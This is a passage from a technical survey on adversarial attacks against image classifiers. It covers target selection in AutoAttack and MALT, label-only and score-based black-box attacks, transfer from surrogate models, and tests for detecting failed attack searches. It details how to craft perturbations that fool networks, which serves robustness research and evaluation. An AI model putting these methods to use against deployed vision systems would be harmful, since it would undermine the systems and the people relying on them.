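A search can also fail by not settling on any class. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, studied attackers who see only the network's output probabilities. Some of their attacks only lower the true class's probability, so the perturbation moves from one wrong class to another. They let the attack run for a few steps, then make the leading wrong class the target. On an ordinary ImageNet network, this raised one attack's success rate from 43% to 70% and another's from 81% to 94%. Choosing a random target instead lowered the rates to 14% and 53%.

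When the second attack used the margin loss, which already follows the leading wrong class, fixing a target made no difference. Fixing a target also did not help significantly on two adversarially trained networks. A target therefore seems able to help in two ways, by giving a search a steady direction when it lacks one and by directing it to classes it would otherwise miss. The gains of MultiTargeted came on adversarially trained networks, so they probably come more from reaching those missed classes. This inference compares different kinds of attack, and Tariolle and Yger tested only 50 images on the adversarially trained networks.

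### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the standard test at a fixed budget, builds targeted runs into its middle two components. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a July 2026 paper that uses AutoAttack to compare networks, lists the same four components that Croce and Hein chose in 2020, in this order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, accepting any error, in one run of 100 steps.
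2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, in one run of 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
3. The targeted version of FAB, also against nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and uses the network's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which in a ten-class problem means every wrong class. An image counts as misclassified if any component succeeds, and each component runs only on the images that earlier components failed to misclassify.

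Croce and Hein justified the targeted versions by comparing nine targeted runs with five indiscriminate runs from random starts. Outside MNIST, targeting made APGD stronger on 35 of 36 networks and FAB stronger on 29 of 32. The largest gain was 12.5 points, on a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. Nine runs take more computation than five, but four more indiscriminate runs are unlikely to have made up that difference. On MNIST, targeted APGD was weaker on six of nine networks and targeted FAB on eight. Gowal and colleagues had seen the same reversal on MNIST.

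Computation was another reason to switch FAB to its targeted version. The indiscriminate version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes. The targeted version compares only the target with the true class. The first component stayed indiscriminate because cross-entropy is widely used and did best against defences that add randomness.

None of the four component attacks is reliable enough to run alone. Targeted APGD was the most reliable, and even on its worst network it left robust accuracy less than 12 points above what the best component achieved there. The largest gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. One CIFAR-10 defence had 32.3% robust accuracy under targeted APGD and 20.4% under Square Attack, while FAB found no errors. The four together reduced it to 18.5%, so even Square Attack missed errors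 that the others found.

### What the targets cost

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes AutoAttack makes on an image that survives every component:

| Component | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD, nine targets | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB, nine targets | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
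| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All four | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

Robust images take most of the computation, because fragile ones drop out early. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, the average number of passes per image ranged from under 200 on networks with no robustness to about 7,600 on one that kept 77% accuracy.

Each extra target adds 200 passes of APGD per image. Trying all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 takes 1,800 passes, but trying all 999 in ImageNet would take 199,800. With many classes, a tester therefore needs a rule for choosing a few targets.

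The simplest rule for choosing target classes, which AutoAttack uses, is to take those with the highest logits. Gao and colleagues' attack tries only a few of the top-ranked classes in order and stops at the first success, so its computation doesn't grow with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, this selection cut running time by 98.5%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a version with three targets came close to AutoAttack's success rate in 3% of the time. This speed is useful to a developer who wants to measure robustness after every round of training, but a short list of top logits can leave out a class for which the attack would have succeeded.

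### Choosing targets by estimated distance: MALT

MALT, short for Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting, takes account of how fast each gap in logits closes as well as its size. It ranks each wrong class k by

(f_y − f_k) / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖.

This is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to a boundary, computed once at the original image instead of at every step. The paper's lemma for linear classifiers minimises the same ratio with the opposite sign, which, taken literally, would select the farthest class. In the three-class example, a tester who could try only one target with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 would succeed using MALT's rule, which selects class 2, but fail if they chose by logit, which selects class 3.

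The full attack has three steps:

1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and compute a gradient for each.
2. Rank them by the ratio and keep the nine with the smallest estimated distances.
3. Run targeted APGD with the DLR loss against each in turn, stopping at the first error.

This takes at most 1,900 passes, of which the ranking accounts for only 100. Melamed and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack in ℓ∞ on nine robust networks:

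| | CIFAR-100, four networks | ImageNet, five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Additional images misclassified under MALT | 0 to 7 | 1 to 3 |
| Running time compared with AutoAttack | 3.4 to 3.9 times faster | 4.9 to 5.2 times faster |

MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on a few more. On the most robust ImageNet network, accuracy was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack. MALT's practical advantage is speed, which comes almost entirely from leaving out AutoAttack's other three components, since AutoAttack's targeted APGD alone takes 1,800 passes, slightly fewer than MALT. MALT's better ranking of target classes let Melamed and colleagues drop those components without losing any successes on these networks.

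AutoAttack failed on two ImageNet photographs where MALT succeeded by targeting classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. AutoAttack's targeted runs stop at the ninth, so they could not have reached either class. Such cases are rare, as the table shows. But across all successful attacks on one ImageNet network, the class that worked was first in MALT's order more often than in the logit order, which saves time when an attack stops at its first success.

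Limiting the candidates to 100 classes seems harmless, since scoring every ImageNet class left robust accuracy on that network at the same 59.84%. The choice of solver mattered more, since attacking MALT's targets with FAB instead of APGD left robust accuracy at 60.64%.

The ranking depends on gradients at the original image remaining informative some distance away. Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradients changed within the budget. The change was very small along random directions and larger along adversarial ones, but no larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, even though ImageNet inputs had 49 times as many values. A ranking also requires less accuracy than a distance estimate, because errors don't affect it if they leave the order of the classes intact. In the photograph whose successful target ranked 52nd, the logits followed a noticeably curved path, but the ranking still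 led to a class that worked.

A network that hides its gradients would be harder to attack with MALT, because the estimated distances could be meaningless and MALT drops Square Attack, the only component of AutoAttack that needs no gradients. On the defence where Square Attack beat targeted APGD by 12 points, choosing better targets might not have made up the difference. MALT is a sensible way to save time on adversarially trained networks with many classes, but a tester facing an unfamiliar defence should also run a gradient-free attack.

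### Targeted runs against random restarts

A tester with passes to spare can aim at another class or start again from another point. Scionis and colleagues let their selection procedure decide. Besides a basic indiscriminate run of each minimum-perturbation solver, it could buy runs from five random starts or runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and any error counted. It divided 12,000 passes as follows:

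| Norm | Basic runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

The allocation for 4,000 passes included no targeted runs in any norm. The allocation for 8,000 devoted 2,800 passes to them in ℓ0 and 2,200 in ℓ2, but none in the other two norms. In ℓ0 and ℓ2, targeted runs were worth adding only after the basic runs and some restarts.

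This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Croce and Hein, in which targeting almost always helped in ℓ∞. One likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. Croce and Hein compared a targeted attack with an indiscriminate version of itself. The selection procedure counted only improvements that the rest of the ensemble had not already made, and by then several solvers and losses had been tried on the same images. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, APGDmin used most of the passes, with both cross-entropy and DLR. Cross-entropy pushes towards every wrong class at once, so with random starts it may already have found much of what targeted runs would add.

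In ℓ0, the main solver was σ-zero, whose loss is based on the margin of the true class, so it tends to move toward the runner-up class. That would leave more errors for targeted runs to find. But FMN also uses a margin loss and received no targeted runs in any norm, so the loss can't be the whole explanation.

The rules of the procedure probably mattered too. ALMA can't start from random points, so its targeted runs in ℓ2, which received 2,000 passes, did not have to compete with restarts of the same solver. Another rule put targeted runs at a disadvantage, because a run at one class could not receive more passes than the run at the class ranked just above it by logit. If only the fifth-ranked class was useful, the procedure had to run attacks on the four classes above it first, whereas it could add any restart separately. Ranking the classes by estimated distance might have made targeted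 runs look more efficient.

The division was also a compromise between 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet ones. Nine targets cover every possible error on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of the wrong classes on ImageNet, so the result is weak evidence about well-chosen targets in a 1,000-class problem. The 100 passes in ℓ∞ also don't show that targeting is useless there. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, the ensemble was slightly weaker on average than AutoAttack, which uses up to 4,527 passes on targeted runs. The missing targets may be part of the reason, and a tester could check this by moving some of the 8,700 restart passes to targeted runs.

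## Attacking through queries or a substitute model

The searches described so far, apart from Square Attack, follow the network's gradient. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can still look for the smallest perturbation or for an error within a fixed budget. How hard this is depends on whether the network returns scores or only a label.

Take the three-class example with class 2 as the target and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, and look only at the corners of the permitted square:

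| Point | Label | Margin of class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 1 | −2.4 |
| (−0.2, 0.2) | 1 | −1.2 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 1 | −0.8 |
| (−0.2, −0.2) | 2 | 0.4 |

An attacker who sees scores can start at the first point, flip one coordinate at a time and keep every flip that raises the margin, which reaches the error in two flips. An attacker who sees only labels gets the same label at the first three points and cannot tell which is closest to succeeding. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an input that already has a wrong label and work back towards the original.

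### Following the boundary with labels alone

The first such attack to work on large image networks was the Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. (The Brendel–Bethge attack is a later method that does use gradients.) It repeats three steps:

1. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same.
2. Take a smaller step towards the original.
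3. Keep the new point if it still has a wrong label, and otherwise go back.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps should keep the wrong label. A much lower share means the step is too long.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the attack's median ℓ2 distance was about a third shorter than Carlini–Wagner's and 15% longer than DeepFool's. The attack found small perturbations using labels alone, but it needed 1.2 million forward passes per image. Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool needed 44 passes in total.

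Much of that cost comes from throwing away failed steps, although each one shows which side of the boundary a point is on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used this information to estimate the boundary's direction. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. **Bisect.** Query the midpoint between the mislabelled point and the original, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Stop just inside the wrong region.
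2. **Estimate the direction.** Query many copies of this point, each shifted slightly in a random direction u. Give a copy +1 if it has a wanted label and −1 if not, subtract the average of these values, and use the results as weights to average the directions u.
3. **Step.** Move in the estimated direction, deeper into the wrong region. Halve the step until the label is a wanted one.

The estimate works because a flat boundary splits the random directions in half. Their components parallel to the boundary cancel in the average, which leaves the direction perpendicular to it. Subtracting the average value reduces the noise caused by bisection stopping slightly to one side of the boundary.

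Suppose a search for class 2 in the example starts at (−0.5, −0.1), which is 0.51 from the origin. The first bisection ends at a distance of 0.268. With an exact direction estimate, the next two end at 0.214 and 0.205, close to the true minimum of 0.2.

HopSkipJump uses 100√t copies in round t, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds and 20,000 for a little over 40. On a CIFAR-10 network, its indiscriminate attack had a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13 and 0.27.

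### What a targeted start costs

For an indiscriminate run, HopSkipJump blends random noise into the original until the label changes. This rarely produces one chosen label, so a targeted run starts from a real picture of the target class. The attacker has to own such a picture, and it is usually far from the original. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two kinds of start, but its experiments use them this way round.)

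Chen and colleagues measured these median ℓ2 distances, with the indiscriminate figure first and the figure for a random target second:

| Dataset | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Ratio at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.46 / 3.26 | 1.67 / 2.24 | 1.48 / 1.96 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 / 2.53 | 0.21 / 0.41 | 0.13 / 0.21 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.20 / 6.12 | 0.08 / 0.92 | 0.06 / 0.29 | 4.8 |
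| ImageNet | 9.75 / 71.99 | 2.30 / 38.79 | 0.84 / 10.95 | 13.0 |

After 20,000 queries, the ratios on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are close to those Carlini and Wagner found with gradients. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's ratio was only 3.0, so most of the 13-fold gap here probably comes from an unfinished search. Chen and colleagues add that a poorly chosen starting image can trap the attack in a bad local minimum.

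A better start saves queries early on. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, begin with a picture of the target class and blend its smooth areas towards the original, while largely preserving the edges that help the network recognise the target. When progress stalls, they switch to CGBA-H, an attack that follows the boundary much as HopSkipJump does. On ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 distances were:

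| Queries | CGBA-H alone | With the edge-preserving start |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.8 | 41.1 |
| 5,000 | 22.8 | 18.3 |
| 20,000 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

A perturbation of length 41.1, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each colour value by about 27 of its 255 levels, which is easy to see. One of length 4.0 changes each value by fewer than three levels. The new start helps most while the perturbation is still conspicuous and makes little difference once it is faint.

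### Label-only attacks within a fixed budget

An attacker who sees only labels cannot directly maximise confidence, so most fixed-budget attacks in this setting shrink the perturbation until it fits the budget. RayS, an ℓ∞ attack from 2020, searches only perturbations that change every colour value by the same amount, up or down. It flips the sign of the change across large blocks of values, then smaller ones, and keeps a flip if the decision boundary is closer in the new direction.

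In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) improved both RayS's starting direction and its sign flips. RayS starts by brightening every value equally, whereas their attack starts with noise that has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the picture, which takes no queries to generate. On ResNet-50, the average distance to the boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.518 in RayS's. The attack then flips whole runs of values that share a sign, which RayS would split.

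The success rates are for indiscriminate attacks on ResNet-50, tested on 200 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05, or about 13 of 255 levels. ADBA is a variant of RayS that saves queries by comparing flips in pairs.

| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
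| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

With the 3,000-query limit, the new attack needed a median of 39 queries and a mean of 180, so a few difficult pictures used most of the queries. Its lead over ADBA was much smaller on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, where it succeeded 48.5% of the time with 1,000 queries, compared with 45.0% for ADBA.

The same study gives HopSkipJump a success rate of only 21% after 5,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results on the same type of network, where the median ℓ∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, well within the budget. Swaminathan and Akgün also report far worse results for HopSkipJump than its inventors did, with a median targeted ℓ2 distance of 79.6 after 20,000 queries, compared with 10.95 in the inventors' tests. Different pictures and settings may explain some of these differences, but large reported improvements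 over HopSkipJump deserve caution.

For targeted errors, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, adapted RayS by giving it pictures of the target class. They also ran an indiscriminate version with smaller budgets. After 5,000 queries, the success rates were:

| Dataset | Any wrong label | Random target, one target picture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.6% at ε = 0.01 | 81.0% at ε = 0.03 |
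| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% at ε = 0.01 | 30.4% at ε = 0.03 |
| ImageNet | 93.9% at ε = 0.03 | 40.2% at ε = 0.2 |

On ImageNet, the targeted attack succeeded less than half as often with a budget nearly seven times as large.

Finding a starting point again takes many of the queries. GuidedRay needs a perturbation that changes the original by the same amount everywhere, so it cannot start from the target picture. Instead, it crops, rotates, recolours or adds noise to the target picture, keeps only the sign of each difference from the original, and uses one query to test whether a perturbation with those signs gives the target label.

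GuidedRay found a usable starting point for 42% of ImageNet images within 10,000 queries when given one target picture, and for 75% when given ten. RayS, which uses no target picture, never found a starting point. Supplying 30 target pictures raised the success rate at 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%. An attacker's collection of target pictures can therefore matter as much as the algorithm.

These overall rates are more reliable than the paper's figures for a single sign pattern, which seem inconsistent. In one test, only 10% of the patterns from ImageNet target pictures reached the target class at any of 200 distances. In another, 47% reached it even though only one distance was checked, which should have made the test harder.

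Adversarial training blocked most of these attacks. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist perturbations, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images after 5,000 queries, and no competing attack exceeded 1.3%.

### Random search with scores: Square Attack

An attacker who sees scores can measure progress before the label changes. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses them to search within a fixed budget. In ℓ∞ it works as follows:

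1. Start with vertical stripes that shift each colour value by +ε or −ε.
2. Choose a square patch at random and set the shift of each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε.
3. Query the network. Keep the new patch if the loss has improved, and otherwise restore the old one.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The search lowers a loss, which is the margin of the true class for an indiscriminate attack and the cross-entropy of the target label for a targeted one. Every shift uses the full budget, as in the fast gradient sign method, except where clipping to the valid range reduces it.

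The four corners in the earlier table show why large patches help. An indiscriminate search at (0.2, 0.2) starts with a margin of 0.3 between the true class and the runner-up, class 3. Flipping the first coordinate raises the margin to 0.7, and flipping the second leaves it at 0.3, so a search that changes one coordinate at a time finds no change that lowers it. A patch that covers both coordinates can lower the margin to −0.4 in one move.

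*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists Square Attack as a baseline for indiscriminate attacks on ResNet-50. With ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 99.8% of images with an average of 401 queries. Liu and colleagues' label-only attack used fewer queries at the same ε. Scores are at least as useful as labels, because an attacker who has scores can ignore them and run the label-only attack. The difference must therefore come from the design of the two searches, including their starting points, or from the images and network weights in each test.

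### Why confident errors transfer better

An attacker can avoid querying the victim network during the search by running a gradient attack on a substitute network, usually called a surrogate, and then trying the resulting input on the victim. The attack transfers if the victim also makes the error the attacker wants.

A minimal perturbation ends on the surrogate's boundary, so it fails if the victim's boundary is even slightly further away in that direction. Suppose the victim is the three-class example with the two weights for class 2 swapped, so that f2 = −4x1 − 3x2 − 1. The victim's boundary with class 2 is still 0.2 from the origin, but in a slightly different direction. The surrogate's minimal example, (−0.12, −0.16), gives class 2 a margin of −0.04 on the victim, so the attack fails. The most confident example with a budget of 0.4, (−0.24, −0.32), gives class 2 a margin of 0.92.

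More generally, let θ be the angle between the surrogate's attack direction and the direction that raises the wanted margin fastest on the victim. If the victim's boundary is flat and at distance D, a transferred perturbation must have length D / cos θ to reach it. The cosine in the example is 0.96, so the perturbation needs to be only 4% longer than the minimum. With a cosine of 0.25, it would need to be four times as long as the minimum.

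Carlini and Wagner tested how transfer depends on κ, the margin by which their attack requires the target class to lead. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and tried adversarial examples made for one on the other. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Transfer to a network protected by defensive distillation reached the same level only at a κ of about 40. A higher κ also makes the perturbation larger, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of confidence from that of size.

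Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used maximum-confidence attacks and compared networks at the same perturbation budget. They linked transfer to three properties: how steeply the victim's loss changes with its input, how closely the two networks' gradients align, and how much the surrogate's loss landscape varies. The first two appear in the linear approximation, where a step of length r along the surrogate's gradient raises the victim's loss by r times the length of the victim's gradient times cos θ, with θ the angle between the two gradients. The third matters because an attack on a surrogate with an irregular loss can stop at a local maximum that the victim's loss lacks. Attacks often transferred better from simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates.

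Confidence on the surrogate is therefore useful only if it comes from something the victim also recognises. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) explains this with probabilities. An attack looks for pictures that are close to the original and are likely examples of the target class according to the surrogate, but they may be unlikely examples according to the victim. If a picture contains strong visual evidence of the target class, both networks should recognise it.

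### Why a chosen label transfers less easily

An indiscriminate example succeeds if the victim no longer ranks the true class first, even if the substitute and the victim choose different wrong labels. A targeted example must make both networks choose the same wrong label, so it has to contain features that both use as evidence for that label.

Indiscriminate attacks can transfer at high rates. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 75% to 92% of PGD examples transferred, depending on the network. Targeted attacks often transfer far less, partly because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks once the surrogate is confident in the target class. With only one competing class, raising the target's probability from 99% to 99.9% increases its logit margin from 4.6 to 6.9 but lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.009, even though the example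 might need the extra margin to transfer.

*Everywhere Attack* (2025) reviews earlier work that identified this fading gradient and the resulting small margin as obstacles to targeted transfer. It also cites a 2021 finding by Zhao, Liu and Larson that targeted attacks need many more iterations to converge than indiscriminate ones, so a tester who stops both after the same few steps will exaggerate the gap between them.

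Losses that keep rewarding a larger lead have narrowed the gap. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) used ResNet-50 as the surrogate to craft examples for random target classes, then tested them on four transformers, a different family of networks. It also fine-tuned the finished examples using the surrogate's internal features and averaged the intermediate results.

| Loss | Average targeted transfer | With averaged fine-tuning |
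|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Target logit | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Margin | 12.1% | 16.2% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss almost quadrupled the success rate, but the best combination in the table still failed on more than four-fifths of attempts.

Another approach is to train a second network, called a generator, to produce the perturbations, which can contain recognisable features of the target class. *Everywhere Attack* notes that early generators handled only one target class each, which is impractical for 1,000 classes. Later generators take the target class as an input. A classifier often assigns the perturbations from *Dual-Flow* (2025) to the target class even without the original picture. This supports the idea that shared target features help an attack transfer.

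### Targeted transfer across victims and datasets

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, trained a generator that takes the original picture and one picture of the target class. It learns to make the surrogate's internal features for the altered picture resemble those for the target picture. They trained it on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800 with a budget of 16/255. The table gives average success over those 800 targets with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, alongside GAKer, an earlier generator that also takes a target picture:

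| Victim | GAKer | Gonçalves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 23.1% | 56.9% |
| EfficientNet | 13.4% | 48.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.8% | 34.6% |
| VGG-19 | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 5.0% | 15.1% |
| ViT (transformer) | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.1% | 0.3% |

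ResNet-152 was almost as easy to attack as the surrogate itself, against which the new generator succeeded on 63.3% of attempts. The two transformers and the adversarially trained networks were much harder. A transfer rate therefore means little unless both the surrogate and the victim are named.

Gonçalves and colleagues also attacked victim models trained on other datasets, with labels the surrogate had not been trained on. With the same surrogate, the attacks succeeded 8% to 11% of the time on a set of 200 bird species, well above the 0.5% that random labels would give. On CIFAR-10 they succeeded 11.8% of the time, but random labels would match the target about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the attacker controlled the label.

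In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a public model that matches pictures to text, as the surrogate. The attacker describes the target and the other classes in words, then optimises one perturbation to add to every picture. The attack needs neither the victim's training data nor a surrogate trained for the same task. Across 85 networks, the highest success rates were 99.4% on CIFAR-10, 98.2% on CIFAR-100 and 85.1% on ImageNet, but a typical network may be harder to attack.

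Transfer can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Xu and colleagues report a reduction of nearly 80% when they combined their perturbation with existing query attacks. Liu and colleagues caution that attacks guided by a surrogate lose much of their advantage when the surrogate and target networks have very different designs or training data.

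## Checking whether the search has failed

When an attack succeeds, one forward pass confirms that the altered input gets a wrong label, and measuring δ confirms the size of the change. A failed attack is ambiguous, because there may be no adversarial example within the budget or the search may have missed one. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete, and proving there is none is coNP-complete. No known method solves either problem quickly in the worst case, so testers of large networks usually have to look for signs that the search went wrong.

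### Six ways for a search to fail

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, sorted failures into six kinds and gave each an automatic test.

| Failure | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Give the faulty component a stand-in derivative |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the input | Average the loss over many random changes |
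| Last point returned instead of the best | The returned point has the right label, but an earlier one had a wrong label | Keep the best point |
| Search stopped too soon | The last 10 steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Part of the defence ignored | The example fools a simplified model but not the full one | Attack every component together |
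| Search stuck in a bad region | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The first two failures are forms of gradient masking. In the first, a component such as JPEG compression has no useful derivative, or rounding sets the gradient to zero, as in defensive distillation. JPEG compression barely changes how a picture looks, so the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and compute the gradient in the backward pass as if it changed nothing. In the second, a gradient exists but following it doesn't reliably improve the loss, because the defence adds randomness or makes the loss jagged. The 10% threshold doesn't need to be exact, because the average variation was 41% and 100% on the two noisy defences that Pintor and colleagues tested, and about 3% or less on the others.

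The earlier one-coordinate example, with a margin of (x − 0.2)² − 0.01, shows the third failure. With a step of 0.17, PGD moves from 0 to 0.17, where the classifier is wrong, then to 0.34, where it is right, and keeps alternating between those two points. After an even number of steps, code that returns the last point reports a failure. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks.

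The fourth test can miss a wrong step size. With the earlier step of 0.35, the best loss stops improving after the first step, so the search appears to have converged without finding an error. The sixth test detects the problem, because the search keeps alternating between the same two points when the budget is unlimited.

Pintor and colleagues recommend running the first two tests on about ten inputs before the attack, because the full run is pointless if the gradient is masked. The next three tests use data recorded during the attack. The unlimited attack comes last, again on about ten inputs.

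Passing all six tests doesn't prove that the search succeeded. In the three-class example with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, a search that follows the runner-up stops at (0.4, 0) and misses the error 0.2 away. It still passes all six tests, because the gradient is exact and steady, the search has converged, and an unlimited budget would let it reach class 3.

### What the remedies changed

Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven published defences, using 100 images for each. The table gives robust accuracy under the original attack, under the stronger of two APGD runs (one with cross-entropy loss, one with DLR loss), and after the remedies were applied.

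| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original | Better APGD run | After remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradient rounded to zero | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only each layer's largest outputs | Noisy gradient | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Noisy gradient | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
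| Detector based on nearby predictions | Steps too small | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with an added output layer | Attack ignored the defence | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | Steps too small | 75% | 2% | 3% |

As controls, they attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. No test triggered on either, and robust accuracy was 0% and 48%.

APGD adjusts its own step size, which was enough to defeat the diverse ensemble. It doesn't average away noise or supply a missing derivative, so it still greatly overstated the robustness of k-winners-take-all and JPEG compression. Choosing the better of two runs also hides some large failures. APGD with cross-entropy left defensive distillation with 99% robust accuracy, more than the original attack did, and APGD with DLR left the detector based on nearby predictions with 68%.

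The original attack on JPEG compression ran DeepFool against the network without the compression. DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary, so a slight change from compression could undo the error. The repaired attack included the compression and maximised confidence. For k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack averaged over 2,000 random points, but two tests still indicated that the search had failed, so the 9% accuracy measured under this attack may still be too high.

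Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six newer defences and called all the results unreliable, because the unlimited attack failed on some images for every network. On five of the networks, it failed on two to five of ten images. These failures are a reason to try other attacks, but a search that gets stuck far from the original image may still have worked well within the standard budget of 8/255.

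The sixth case, a network with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, is more suspicious because robust accuracy stayed at 90% and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images. When Cinà and colleagues later tested a network with this defence in AttackBench, APGD changed every label once it could search over budgets, so the earlier failure probably came from how the attack was set up.

### Checks on the success rate

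An unlimited budget lets the attacker replace a picture with any other picture. The success rate should therefore reach 100%, unless the network gives every input the same label. For a minimum-perturbation attack, which has no budget, this is simply the share of inputs for which it finds any error. (Cinà and colleagues give the expected value as zero, which is correct for robust accuracy but not for success.)

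MNIST results in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) show how running an attack with more steps can help to diagnose a fault. In ℓ1, FMN succeeded on 69.9% of images with 100 steps and 95.4% with 1,000, so it had mostly needed more steps. In ℓ2, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 40.19% with up to 9,000 steps and 40.20% with up to 90,000. The extra steps made almost no difference, which points to a problem with the loss, the gradients or the settings. On one of the networks, the attack succeeded on only 3% of images.

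An attack's success rate should also never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If a fixed-budget attack succeeds on 60% of images at ε = 0.1 and 55% at ε = 0.2, it missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of images at ε = 0.2.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, flags a result as possibly unreliable when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, yields a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Pintor and colleagues caution that this check can miss flawed tests, because gradient-free searches can fail too.

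### Scoring an attack against the best known distances

These tests can show that a search failed, but not by how much. One way to estimate the shortfall is to run many attacks and compare each with the best result from all of them. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues did this in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) with 576 attacks built from interchangeable parts. They found that an attack's relative strength depended heavily on the data, on whether the network was adversarially trained, and on the attacker's norm and computing limits.

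AttackBench applies the idea to existing software. Cinà and colleagues compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and the original authors' code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. Those counts imply 650 experiments, although the paper reports 815.

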